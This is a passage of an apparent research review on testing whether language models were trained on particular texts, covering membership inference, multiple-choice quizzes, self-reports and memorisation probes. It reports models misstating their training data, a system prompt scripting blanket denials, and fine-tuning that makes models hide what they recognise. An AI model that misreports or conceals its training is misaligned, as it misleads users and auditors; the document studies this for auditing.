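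For an OLMo 2 model with one billion parameters, the loss separated ordinary sentences in the training data from text that was not in it with an AUC of 0.60. The AUC did not rise with the number of copies. It was 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 for 10 to 99 and 0.57 for 100 to 999, though the three estimates overlapped widely. Only famous lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies, had a clearly higher AUC, at 0.83. There were just twelve of them, so the true figure could plausibly lie between 0.65 and 0.98.

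Even the score of 0.60 may have little to do with memorization. The original sentence had a lower loss than its edited version in over 90% of pairs, but in the smaller models the gap was about the same whether the original had appeared once or hundreds of times. Nik Khah attributes the gap to authors choosing their words well. "Quite a week" is better English than "rather a week", and a model can learn that without training on Jane Austen. The choice of non-members also affected the result for the twelve famous lines, which scored 0.94 when compared with newly written modern sentences instead of edits.

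Fame is harder to control for. A famous line is common in every large collection of text, so researchers can't easily find a model trained on the novel but not the quotation. But some ordinary sentences are common in OLMo 2's data and rare in Pythia's, so Nik Khah compared the same sentence across the two model families. The family trained on more copies predicted the sentence slightly more easily, but at about 7 billion parameters exposure explained less than 1% of the variation. The effect was no stronger at about 13 billion parameters, the largest size tested. However, in the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the gap between original and edited sentences tended to grow with the number of copies, so much bigger models may show a clearer effect.

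### Inserting documents by coin flip

A controlled experiment can show how seeing a document once in training affects a model. Banaei and colleagues reran the last stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, which covers 50 billion tokens. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents matched on source, length and difficulty, mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts. They then randomly chose one document from each pair to add to the training data. Ai2 had already released a model trained on the same data in the same order but without the added documents, which gave the researchers a nearly perfect reference model.

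Their main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not seen before, with one of each pair inserted once. A single exposure raised the probability of a document's tokens by about 2% on average. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, so training had clearly left a trace. Whether a tester could find it depended on the reference model:

| What the tester compares the model with | AUC for one document | Matched pairs needed to detect a collection |
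|---|---|---|
| Nothing (loss alone) | 0.519 | not reported |
| The public version from before this training stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| A model trained on the original data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The same training run without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 13 |

The best test without a reference model reached only 0.566. A good reference model helps a great deal, but few outsiders could get one, because they would need the developer's data and training recipe to repeat the training without the disputed document.

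Even with the best reference, the test was too unreliable to justify accusing a developer of using a particular document. With a single threshold that flagged 1% of non-members, it caught 3.8% of members. Allowing for noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8%. If one candidate in 500 were a member, more than 99% of the documents flagged by the basic test would be false alarms. Results varied by source. With a separate threshold for each source, the basic test caught 52% of Stack Exchange posts, which are short and formulaic, but only 5.5% of arXiv papers.

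Repetition made detection much easier. For arXiv papers, the share caught at a 1% false-alarm rate rose from 6% with one copy to 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight. These percentages are rough, because each of the repeated groups had only about 100 pairs. Nik Khah found that hundreds of copies made no difference, but scored single sentences without a close reference model. A sentence may be too short to show the effect. When Banaei and colleagues scored only the first 16 tokens of each paper, the AUC was 0.587 even with their best reference model, compared with 0.726 for 4,096 tokens.

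Collections are also easier to detect than single documents, because the noise averages out. Thirteen matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A publisher with a large archive could use this, but only if it also has comparable documents that the developer didn't use. Inserting so many arXiv papers also made *other* arXiv papers more probable, and this effect was larger than that of inserting any particular paper. When the test compared 13 arXiv papers that were never inserted with unseen Stack Exchange posts, it wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time, and adding documents doesn't fix this kind of error.

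After the full official chat training recipe, 89% of the average effect remained, although the AUC for single documents fell from 0.767 to 0.697. Later pretraining reduced the effect more, and documents inserted in roughly the first sixth of the run kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end. The experiment covers one small model and only the final stage of its pretraining, so it can't show how much remains of a document seen trillions of tokens earlier.

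A test can also fail because the tester has a different version of the text. Banaei and colleagues inserted some papers as LaTeX source, and scoring their PDF text recovered only about 35% of the effect. Paraphrasing causes a similar problem. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) had GPT-4 rewrite training texts, and the rewritten texts' scores overlapped with those of both the originals and texts outside the training data. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) found that membership tests became much less accurate when the models had trained on paraphrases of the disputed texts. A developer could therefore train on a reworded book without the test detecting it, so a negative result is weak evidence that the book was not used.

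### DE-COP: picking the original from four versions

All these tests need token probabilities, which many commercial chatbots don't reveal. An alternative is to give the model a question that it should answer better if it has seen the text, and to score the answers. Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DE-COP*, do this with multiple-choice questions:

1. Take about 30 passages from a book, each around 128 tokens long.
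2. Have another language model write three paraphrases of each passage. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude 2.0.
3. Show the model under test all four versions, labelled A to D, and ask which is the real passage.
4. Ask again with the versions in every possible order. Four items have 24 orderings, so 30 passages give 720 answers. This is necessary because models tend to favour certain letters whatever the options are.
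5. Calculate the share of correct answers, and compare it with the share for books published from 2023 onward, which the models under test could not have seen.

Random guessing on DE-COP would be right 25% of the time. On bestsellers and other books from 2021 or earlier, ChatGPT was right 72% of the time and Claude 2.1 73%. DE-COP is far more sensitive than asking a model to continue a passage. Given the first 32 tokens, ChatGPT came close to the original in only 1.4% of cases and Claude in 8%. For models that reveal probabilities, DE-COP separated older books from new ones with an average AUC of 0.921. This AUC is for ranking whole books, not single passages.

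A model might answer correctly without having seen the book if the paraphrases read like machine writing. The baseline is meant to correct for this, since the new books have machine paraphrases too. Duarte and colleagues also gave the task to ten people, who were right only 34% of the time and did slightly better on the new books. This suggests the paraphrases of older books weren't easier for people to spot, but a model may detect patterns that people miss. When ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases instead of Claude, Claude's AUC fell from 0.948 to 0.884, so part of its success probably came from recognising text written by a closely related model.

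Newer models are much better at picking the original passage in DE-COP, but they can often do so without having seen it. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2026) tested DE-COP on passages from scientific papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the original for 92% of passages from 2020 and 82% of passages from papers written after its training cutoff, so it was plainly using something other than memory on the newer papers. On old and new versions of Wikipedia articles, GPT-4o scored 75% and 76%. The AUC for separating seen from unseen passages was close to 0.5, or chance, for every model. Janicki and colleagues judged each passage separately, so a ten-point difference might still be informative when combined over 30 passages from one book.

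Publication date is a problem for DE-COP too, since it compares older books with newer ones. Hallinan and colleagues retested it and got AUCs of about 0.85 for two versions of GPT-3.5 on books, but between 0.43 and 0.56 on Wikipedia articles. They also tested it on the chat-training data of early Tülu models, which the developers had published. DE-COP scored between 0.43 and 0.52 there, while the plain loss scored between 0.77 and 0.92, though the non-members came from datasets that the developers had rejected, which may have made them easier to tell apart by loss. Hallinan and colleagues suspect that weaker models are bad at multiple-choice questions. DE-COP's good results come mostly from well-known books.

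People also quote and discuss well-known books more online. Duarte and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be trained on much of a bestseller this way, even if the developer never used the book itself. This is less likely for a random passage from the middle of a long novel, which few websites will have quoted. But training on reviews and plot summaries might still help a model reject a clumsy paraphrase, because they contain information about the characters and the author's style. Comparing a book with a newer one by the same author, as Cooper and colleagues did for *The Hunger Games*, would remove some of the difference in style but not the difference in how much people have written about each book.

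### Contamination quizzes and missing words

Researchers use the same multiple-choice format to test whether a model has already seen the questions in a benchmark. Duarte and colleagues report that in Golchin and Surdeanu's *Data Contamination Quiz*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 picked out real items from well-known test sets more often than chance. Fu and colleagues point out that a model can always pick the right option by accident, so they consider such quizzes suitable for judging a whole dataset but not a single question. Even across a whole dataset, a model will beat chance on questions it has never seen if the real ones read more naturally than the altered ones.

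To let models express degrees of familiarity, Janicki and colleagues gave each model a paper's title and three passages: an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated passage. The model rated from 0 to 10 how likely each passage was to come from the paper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet put the three in the right order for 74% of the older papers and 76% of the papers it couldn't have seen. The ratings reflected how well a passage fitted the title and gave no useful information about whether the model had trained on the paper.

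Another approach is to hide a word that is hard to guess and ask the model to fill it in. In *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025) used a small model to find surprising words, such as the last word of "you're basically a hexagon", and tested larger models on them. They counted a passage as memorised if the model got at least two such words right. Of the fiction passages that GPT-4 "recognised" in this way, about 82% came from older, popular books and the rest from books published in 2023. The figure was 57% for a test that asked for a continuation, compared with about 50% for guessing.

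Asking a model to fill in missing words gives better evidence than asking it multiple-choice questions, because a sense of good style rarely helps it guess a word like "hexagon". This method doesn't remove the other confounds, since the older books were also the famous ones. It also did worse on news. When it was tested on articles from the *New York Times* lawsuit and CNN articles from 2023, between 55% and 70% of the articles it flagged as GPT-4 training data were from the *Times*.

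### DIS-CO: naming a film from one frame

A similar test exists for vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DIS-CO*, collected 140 frames from each of 100 films and asked models to name the film. Forty frames per film were "neutral", showing subjects such as landscapes, objects or minor characters. The models had to produce the title themselves, which makes lucky guesses rare.

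GPT-4o correctly named the film from 34% of neutral frames for films released in 2022 or earlier, and from 0.2% for films released in 2024. To see how much it could work out from a description, the researchers also gave it written captions of the frames, and it named the older films correctly 13% of the time. For 23% of the older films' neutral frames, it named the film from the image but not from the caption. People who had seen a film recognised 19% of its neutral frames, compared with about 2% for people who hadn't.

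Part of the gap between 34% and 0.2% has nothing to do with images, because the titles of many 2024 films were probably missing from GPT-4o's training data and the model couldn't name them. When given four titles to choose from, it picked the right one for 72% of neutral frames from older films and 41% of those from the new ones. Guessing would give 25%, so the model could often match a frame to a film it hadn't been trained on.

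The captions are also an imperfect control, because a small model wrote them and they can't include every detail of the lighting, costumes or animation style. Scenes from popular films also appear in trailers, reviews and fan pages, and GPT-4o did better on films that had earned more at the box office. DIS-CO gives fairly good evidence that GPT-4o's training included images from many of these films, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI used the films themselves.

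### Overlap and uncertainty

Hallinan and colleagues propose a test that needs only the model's ordinary text output. They give the model the first half of a document and ask it to continue, usually 50 times. For each attempt, they calculate an overlap rate, defined as the share of the real second half made up of word sequences that also appear in the model's version. They combine these scores, for example by taking the highest, and classify the document as part of the training data if the result exceeds a threshold.

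On GPT-4, the test had an AUC of 0.84 with old and new Wikipedia articles, as good as many tests that use probabilities. With old and new versions of the same articles, its AUC was only 0.57. A likely reason is that a model can learn the names and dates of a 2015 event from other texts, and so reproduce many of an article's phrases when continuing it. It can't do that for an event absent from its training data. The test may therefore detect whether the training data covered the subject as much as whether it included the article.

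In *As If We've Met Before*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a model's uncertainty to detect which books it was trained on. Their method, COPYCHECK, requires retraining the model and reading its internal scores, so access to its outputs alone is not enough. They label every suspect book "seen", add an equal number of recent books labelled "unseen", and fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to tell the two labels apart. Then they run slightly different versions of the fine-tuned model and measure how much the answers vary. On two of Meta's 7-billion-parameter models, using low variation to identify the books the models had really seen gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on seen and unseen books) of about 90%.

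COPYCHECK could have reached that figure from publication dates alone, because every unseen book dated from 2023 or later. A recent book among the suspects is labelled "seen" but resembles the recent books labelled "unseen", so the model gets contradictory examples and its predictions become less certain. An older book causes no such conflict. The same pattern might appear in a model trained on none of the books. Running COPYCHECK on such a model would test this.

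### What a correct answer is evidence of

In all these quizzes, the model outputs a letter, a word or a film title, not a claim about its training. Researchers infer whether it was trained on the suspect material by comparing its accuracy on that material with its accuracy on material it can't have seen. The model has to choose an option even for a text it has never encountered, so a single answer of "B" could come from memory, stylistic cues or luck.

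A single answer may therefore be very weak evidence that a text was in the training data. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a passage was in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data, and the model picks the original from four versions. Using Janicki and colleagues' rates of correct answers for scientific papers, 92% for those in the training data and 82% for those outside it, the chance rises to about 53%. Many answers about one book can together provide meaningful evidence, provided that the comparison books are equally famous and their original passages are equally easy to guess.

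Developers can also change a model's answers to these tests by fine-tuning it. In the DIS-CO study, Duarte and colleagues fine-tuned a small vision-language model to respond to frames from *Moana* with "Copyrighted Content" instead of the title, and about 500 frames were enough. The model then gave the same response to 63% of neutral frames from *The Lion King* and 45% from *Frozen*, although the fine-tuning had used neither film. Its responses depended on whether a frame looked like *Moana* and no longer showed which films it could recognise.

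## Asking a model what it was trained on

The simplest way to check whether a chatbot trained on a book is to ask it. The chatbot may claim a text that was not in its training data (a *false yes*) or deny one that was (a *false no*). A test should count these errors separately because overall accuracy can hide them. If 5 of the 100 books in a test were in the training data, a chatbot that always answers no will be right about 95 books but wrong about all 5 that it trained on.

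### Bard and Gmail

In March 2023, the week Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public, a user asked Bard where its dataset came from. Bard's reply listed public sources such as Wikipedia and GitHub, data from partner companies, and Google's internal data, including "data from Google Search, Gmail, and other products". A screenshot spread on Twitter, and on 21 March a Google account replied that Bard "is not trained on Gmail data".

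Willison (2023), in *Don't trust AI to talk accurately about itself*, explains Bard's answer as ordinary text prediction. A list of well-known Google products is a likely continuation of the words "Google's internal data", whether or not the list is true. Bard could search the web, and Google had published a description of the training data for LaMDA, the model behind Bard. Half of that data was dialogue from public forums, and the rest was web pages, Wikipedia and programming sites, with no email. Bard either ran no search or misreported what it found.

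Google's later statements were narrower than the tweet. The Register's *Google says it did not train its AI chatbot Bard on your private emails* quotes a spokesperson as saying that Google does not use "personal data from your Gmail" to improve Bard. Skiff, a company with a rival email service, objected that Google might define "personal" narrowly and that a present-tense statement does not cover past training. Its post, excerpted in beSpacific's *Why won't Google give a straight answer on whether Bard was trained…*, also pointed out that Google had trained an earlier feature, Smart Compose, on users' emails. The objection about tense is fair for the later wording but weak for the tweet, since "is not trained on" normally describes how a model was made.

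Google's denial is probably true, but the evidence for it comes only from Google's statements and its paper. Blake Lemoine, a former employee, claimed that Bard did train on Gmail. Outsiders could not check either claim because they had no access to the data. Google also admitted more generally, on its help page, that Bard "does not have the ability to determine these facts". If so, a denial from Bard would have been no more reliable than its claim about Gmail.

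### A denial written by the developer

A chatbot's denial may come directly from its developer. In March 2024, Databricks released a language model called DBRX without disclosing its training data. Willison (2024), in *Annotated DBRX system prompt*, quotes the instructions that Databricks gave the model in its public demo. Databricks told the model "You were not trained on copyrighted books", and said the same of lyrics, poetry, journalism and transcripts of videos. It also instructed the model not to divulge details of its training data.

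In a source code comment above this text, a developer calls it "likely not entirely accurate". The developer explains that the model tended to treat everything it knew about as part of its training data, when sometimes the data contained only references to a work. For example, a model can learn the plot of a novel from reviews and then easily output "yes, I trained on that novel".

Databricks dealt with these false yeses by having the model always answer no. According to the comment, this made the answers more accurate, which may be true if most of the works people asked about were missing from the data. But it also guarantees a false no for any copyrighted book that was in the data. A novelist who asked the demo about a book would have received the same sentence, written in advance by Databricks, whatever the book.

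### Stated knowledge cutoffs

A prompt can also supply a correct answer. A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which it has little or no training data. Anthropic's September 2026 system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the model's reliable cutoff as the end of June 2026, and Willison notes that the model's documentation gives the same month. Fable 5.1 can therefore state the date correctly just by repeating its instructions, and it would probably repeat the date even if Anthropic had mistyped it.

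Models can be quite good at reporting what is in their context, the text they are processing. The published prompt for Fable 5.1 no longer mentions a tool for ending conversations. When Willison asked the model about the tool, it described detailed rules for it and attributed them to extra instructions that followed the published part. He concluded that Anthropic had not published the whole prompt. This is plausible because those instructions would have been in the model's context when it answered. Training documents are not in the context unless a user pastes one in or a search tool retrieves it, so an accurate report about the prompt is no reason to trust a report about the training data.

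Without help from a prompt, models often get their own cutoff wrong. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, put 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 to a range of models and looked for dates at which the answers suddenly got worse:

| Model | Cutoff the model gave | Developer's stated cutoff | Where the answers got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2023 | November 2024 | Late 2024 |
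| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 |

Both models gave dates that were too early, so their answers wrongly excluded a year or more of training data. A likely explanation for GPT-OSS-120B's date is that the model learned it from text about its predecessors. September 2021 was the documented cutoff for OpenAI's models in early 2023, so it must appear in many web pages and saved chatbot conversations.

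Even an accurate cutoff is only a rough guide to what a model was trained on. Pęzik and colleagues found that the answers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 got worse for questions about events from February 2023 onward, and again from December 2024 onward, and that it declined nearly half of the questions about the period in between. *Dated Data* (2024) distinguishes the cutoff that a developer reports from the *effective cutoff* for a particular source, which may be much earlier. According to Ai2, the two differ because a recent crawl of the web includes many outdated pages and because software that removes near-duplicates affects which version of a page is kept. A cutoff of June 2026 also doesn't show that a particular novel from 2019 was in the data.

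### Claims to know a fact

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, compared what models claim to know with what they can answer. They were interested in financial forecasting, where a model that already knows last year's share prices will look like a brilliant forecaster. Their test uses 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as the inflation rate in June 2023:

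1. Ask for the value, with four options to choose from (three for interest-rate decisions).
2. Ask again in a separate prompt, with each option listed twice, once with "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" followed by a best guess.
3. Compare the claims from the second prompt with the answers to the first.

To measure knowledge, the researchers left out numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure. On the remaining 1,340 facts, guessing would score about 27%.

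False noes were very common. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 76% of these facts correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the full set of 2,226. Those two figures are not strictly comparable, but GPT-5 was also right about 61% of the facts it said it did not know. If it guessed at random whenever it did not know the answer, it knew nearly half of those facts. Some of these denials may be reasonable caution, since a model with a vague idea of the inflation rate can rule out two options without being sure of the answer. But guesswork does not explain why, among the facts it said it did not know, GPT-5 got 75% right for the period its knowledge covered but only 33% for later facts.

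Models incorrectly reported that they could answer questions about events near the end of their knowledge. The accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B fell to chance for events after mid-2021, but the model still reported that it could answer questions about events up to early 2023, seven quarters later. Meta's stated cutoff was December 2023.

Qian and colleagues also told the models to answer as if it were the month before each event. This cut the share of facts that GPT-5 reported already knowing from 39% to 1%, but barely changed its accuracy. The DBRX prompt probably also reduced the model's claims of knowledge without removing the knowledge itself.

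These results concern facts. Questions about which documents a model was trained on are harder. For example, thousands of web pages give the inflation rate for June 2023, and the weights don't record which of them the model learned it from.

### Checking answers against the training data

Researchers who study contamination have mostly avoided asking models directly what they were trained on. Fu and colleagues grouped 50 papers on detecting contamination by method, and none of the groups relies on a model's yes-or-no answer about whether it saw the data. The closest method is to ask the model for a sample of the data. In *Did ChatGPT cheat on your test?*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues asked ChatGPT to produce the first items of well-known test sets, reasoning that it could do this only if it had trained on them.

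*Time Travel in LLMs* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) compared this request with a more specific prompt, which names the dataset, gives the beginning of one item and asks for the exact rest, on 14 portions of seven datasets. When asked for the first items, GPT-4 never produced them and gave only details such as the data format, possibly because of safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text. The method labels such replies "suspicious", so on a strict count the request for first items got none of the 14 right. A more generous count gave it 9, but Golchin and Surdeanu call that count unrealistic. The specific prompt got all 14 right.

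That perfect score shows only that the automated method agreed with two human experts about what counts as a copy. The researchers did not have GPT-4's training data, so the experts decided which portions it had trained on by judging whether its completions matched the originals, and the method applied the same rule. If GPT-4 had trained on a dataset but could not recite it, both would have labeled the dataset clean. For GPT-3.5, the experts found only one contaminated portion out of 14, so a method that always answered "clean" would have matched the specific prompt's score of 13.

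A later experiment by the same researchers did use known training data. For *Data Contamination Quiz* (2023), they further trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 1,000 items from each of two new datasets. They then showed the models an original item alongside three versions with some words replaced by synonyms, and asked which one came from the dataset. The models could also choose "none of the provided options", which makes the quiz closer to a direct question than DE-COP is.

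The models picked out between 70% and 87% of the planted items. For items from the same datasets that were not planted, they picked the original only 2% to 5% of the time. But this low false positive rate depends partly on the design, since the researchers put the originals in positions that each model rarely chose. When they gave GPT-4 100 questions with four altered versions and no original, so that the right answer was always "none", it chose option A 29 times. The planted items were also much easier to recognise than ordinary training data, because the models had trained on them just before the quiz rather than somewhere among trillions of other tokens.

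Nothing in ordinary training selects for accurate self-knowledge, as Blandfort and Pawar observe, so some researchers have tried to add it. In *MIA-Tuner*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained six chat models to answer yes or no when asked whether a text was in their pretraining data. The average AUC was 0.97, and one model passed 0.95 after training on 60 labelled examples. However, the "yes" texts were Wikipedia articles created before 2017 and the "no" texts described events after March 2024, so the score has the same weakness as other tests that compare old texts with new ones. The main results also omit how the models answered the same question before this extra training, so they don't show how much it helped. The researchers also succeeded in training models *not* to give a valid answer, so a developer could use the method to hide training data.

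No one appears to have published a test that asks a current model directly what it was trained on and checks the answers against its actual training data. Such a test would be fairly easy to run on the open OLMo models. Researchers could ask, with no system prompt, about documents in the public training corpus and closely matched documents outside it, using a tool such as *OLMoTrace* to check the corpus for stray copies of the outside documents. They would also need to vary the prompt format, since Šekrst found that chat-trained models mostly drop their trained self-descriptions when a prompt lacks the usual chat formatting. For closed models, outsiders can only use indirect tests such as DE-COP, which Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) applied to OpenAI's models and paywalled books in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*.

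Results from other subjects suggest that error rates would differ greatly between models. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) tested whether models could tell that invented court cases did not exist. GPT-3.5 wrongly answered that they existed 66% to 97% of the time, depending on the court, and GPT-4 did so at most 7% of the time. Llama 2 never made this error, but neither would a model that always answers no.

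Models also differ in how often they decline to answer when they lack the information. In their test on news events, Pęzik and colleagues told every model to write "I don't know" when it could not answer. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions about events after its knowledge cutoff, while GPT-OSS-120B declined 32% of the questions about events after its own. A model that guesses about news events may well guess about its training data too, but the test did not measure this. A model that rarely guesses could also still repeat a false denial from its prompt.

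## Whether models can detect their own memorised text

When a model recites a passage from its training data, it gives the right words far higher probabilities than it would give to new text. To recognise the passage as memorised, the model would need *activations* (the numbers it computes on the way to each next token) that differ between memorised text and text that is merely predictable, and it would have to be able to use that difference when answering questions. Researchers have mostly studied the activations, and mostly in small open-weight models, because they need to read the model's internal numbers.

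### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token. In Pythia 1B, which has 16 layers, each list has 2,048 numbers. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes one of these lists and predicts some property of the text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_dh_d + b

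The h values are the model's activations, and training the probe sets the w values and b. A score above zero means "memorised". Building one takes four steps:

1. Collect passages that the model can recite and similar passages that it can't.
2. Run both groups through the model and save the activations at one layer. The model's own weights don't change.
3. Adjust the probe's weights until its scores separate the two groups.
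4. Test the probe on passages left out of its training.

The first step, choosing memorised and unmemorised passages, is the hardest to get right because a probe will use any difference between the two groups. If the memorised passages are licences and speeches and the others are forum posts, the probe can score well by detecting legal language. It would then flag a new contract as memorised even if the model had never seen it.

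### The 99.9% probe

In *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, Slonski (2024) found a single neuron in layer 10 of Pythia 1B that separated memorised from non-memorised text with 99% accuracy. Slonski started with 100 texts that the model predicted very confidently, including famous speeches, Bible passages and licences, and paired each with a similar text that the model had not memorised. Slonski then labelled 10,000 tokens by hand and looked for the neurons whose activations differed most between the two groups.

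Hand-labelling is slow, so Slonski used another neuron in the same layer to label two million tokens of web text, half of them as memorised. Probes trained on those labels matched them 99.9% of the time. Nobody had checked the labels, so this figure mainly measures how well one part of the model predicts another.

Slonski also warns that the memorised tokens came from particular kinds of text, such as books and disclaimers, while the other tokens came from all kinds, so the probe may have learned to distinguish the kinds of text. Accuracy stayed close to 100% on a smaller set that matched speeches with speeches and licences with licences. This only partly addresses the concern, because the memorised texts were still more famous and Slonski had chosen them because the model was confident about them, so the probe could be detecting fame or confidence.

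The probe's false alarms suggest that it responds to familiar types of sentence as well as to memorised ones. Slonski examined 1,000 sequences that the probe flagged even though the model predicted them badly on average. About 79% were memorised except for a few tokens, often because a website had reused a template with new names. Another 18% were disclaimers or phrases such as "Click here to", which Slonski judged not to be memorised.

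Surrounding text affects the probe too. These are its average scores for speeches, from 0 (not memorised) to 100 (memorised), at a middle layer and at the last one:

| Text | Layer 5 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech not memorised | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| The same, introduced as a passage from the Bible | 58.4 | 2.2 |
| The same, after five memorised speeches | 76.4 | 25.1 |
| Memorised speech | 82.6 | 98.6 |
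| The same, introduced as "a random text" | 82.2 | 98.6 |
| The same, after five exact copies of itself | 15.2 | 40.8 |

A false label raised the score at layer 5, but the effect had almost disappeared by the last layer. In the last row, where the prompt already contained the speech, the memorisation score fell by more than half, while the score from a second probe, trained to detect repetition, rose from 2.5 to 100. The activations therefore seem to reflect, at least partly, whether the model is recalling words from training or copying them from the prompt, which the output alone can't show because the words are the same either way.

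### Passages the probe has never seen

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) designed a stricter test. They paired each memorised text with a reworded version in the same style. In the MIT software licence, for example, "Permission is hereby granted" became "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions". They trained a probe on all but one pair, tested it on the remaining pair, and repeated this for every pair. A probe that had only learned the wording of the MIT licence would fail on the other texts.

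They also measured how well a probe could separate two reworded versions, neither of which the model had memorised. In the middle layers of Mistral 7B, it was right roughly 80% of the time, and a less careful study would have counted all of that as memorisation. Rupa and Andy subtracted it:

gap = accuracy on memorised against reworded − accuracy on reworded against reworded

Averaged over layers, the gap was 35 percentage points for Pythia 70M, 19 for GPT-2 Medium and 30 for Mistral 7B. The probe was therefore picking up something the memorised texts had in common, but part of that has nothing to do with memory. In a version of the test with seven texts, an untrained copy of Pythia 70M, which can't have memorised anything, had a gap of 19 points, compared with 32 for the trained model. The untrained model's gap was largest in the first layer, while the trained model's was largest in the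 fourth of six.

An original text usually reads better than a reworded one, so a trained model may tell the two apart without having memorised anything, as Nik Khah found with loss. Comparing two reworded versions doesn't rule out this explanation, because both are altered.

The signal the probe reads also doesn't seem to cause the recitation. When Rupa and Andy removed it from the activations at the fourth layer, the gap there fell from 64 points to 16, but the model recited the texts almost as well as before. A check based on this signal could therefore miss some copying. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) similarly cautions that a stable result does not show that a probe has found the cause of memorisation. Its probes separated memorised from other sequences with AUCs between 0.78 and 0.93 on two small models, Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B.

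### Signs of training exposure

Training on a text may also change how a model processes it, even if the model can't recite it. Tests based on loss find little sign of this when the trained-on and unseen texts are well matched, but they use only the model's output. *Neural Breadcrumbs* (Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2026) examines the model's internal activity instead. Its method, memTrace, takes 2,085 measurements from Pythia 1B for each text, including how confident the model is at each layer, how narrowly it concentrates on particular earlier tokens, and how much its activations change from one layer to the next. The researchers then train a classifier on these measurements, using texts already known to be in or out of the training data.

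memTrace had an AUC of 0.89 when distinguishing Wikipedia passages in Pythia 1B's training data from those outside it, while nine other tests scored between 0.49 and 0.52, roughly chance. It averaged 0.85 across several benchmarks. It was much less sensitive to near-copies, recognising only 15% of the Wikipedia training passages after another model replaced about 15% of their words.

In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) trained a classifier that had no access to the model being tested, as Das and colleagues had done for other membership tests. The classifier was right about 86% of the time on WikiMIA, a common benchmark of older and newer Wikipedia text, so no result on that benchmark, including memTrace's, is good evidence that a model's activations reveal its training data.

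Braun's own method compares a probe's accuracy across layers. Before the first layer, the probe can use only which words are in the text, so a trace of training should make it more accurate deeper in the model. To correct for other possible causes of change with depth, Braun takes texts believed to be outside the training data, splits them into two groups with different surface features, and subtracts the pattern these groups produce.

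The method found nothing in GitHub and Wikipedia text from Pythia's training data, for models with 160 million and 410 million parameters. Braun then tested a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose makers had inserted a random selection of benchmark questions into its training data 7 or 50 times. The questions left out came from the same file, so the two groups should not have differed as text. The classifier that never saw the model did no better than guessing. One of four tests looked significant at first (p = 0.0075), but it was for 7 copies rather than 50, and the p-value rose to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for uncertainty in the correction.

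The correction is noisy enough to hide a weak signal, and Braun concludes that it is still unclear whether models have an internal sign of familiarity. Text that appeared thousands of times, such as a popular licence, may well produce such a sign even if 50 copies of a quiz question do not.

The two studies' results conflict for Pythia 410M on Wikipedia text from its training data. Makhija and colleagues report an AUC of 0.87, while Braun found no signal, even before the noisy correction. The studies used different passages, and memTrace can detect more complicated patterns than a linear probe, which may partly explain the conflict. But the main comparison in *Neural Breadcrumbs* does not include a text-only classifier. The benchmark's makers tried to match the training and outside texts, but they also removed outside texts that overlapped too heavily with the training data, which may have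 left a difference that a classifier can learn. On GitHub text, stricter filtering raised memTrace's AUC for Pythia 1B from 0.73 to 0.84. Running a text-only classifier on the same passages would show how much of the score comes from the model. Until then, it is safer to treat 0.85 as an upper limit.

### Why confidence is a poor sign of copying

A model can't identify memorised text from its own confidence alone, though that is the most obvious signal to use, because common facts and clichés that come from no particular text can also have high probabilities. After "The capital of France is", a good model will give "Paris" a probability near 1, because this is a common fact. After "at the end of the", it will give "day" a high probability, because the phrase is a cliché. After "Four score and seven years", it will give "ago" a probability near 1, because it has memorised the Gettysburg Address.

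A long run of confident predictions is stronger evidence, but counting upwards or repeating the prompt produces one too.

Memorised text can't be reliably identified by looking at a model's earlier layers. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) estimated the probability of the next token at each layer of several models. This probability rose sharply in the later layers for both memorised and unmemorised text, which suggests that the jump is a normal part of producing output. Memorised tokens had higher average probabilities in those layers, often by more than 0.5, but an individual token with a high probability could still belong to either group.

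Copied text can also contain tokens that the model finds unlikely, such as the new names in reused templates. Models remember other passages only partly. Slonski describes a model that assigns 80% probability to the original word "provide" and 10% to "supply". Makhija and colleagues found that confidence varied more within texts from the training data than within other texts, with peaks of near-certainty. A model that checked only its average confidence would miss this pattern.

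### Whether a model can use what it has memorised

In all the probe studies, separate software reads the activations and the model reports nothing. A model's activations can contain information that never affects its answers, so a successful probe doesn't show that the model could tell a user which passages it had memorised.

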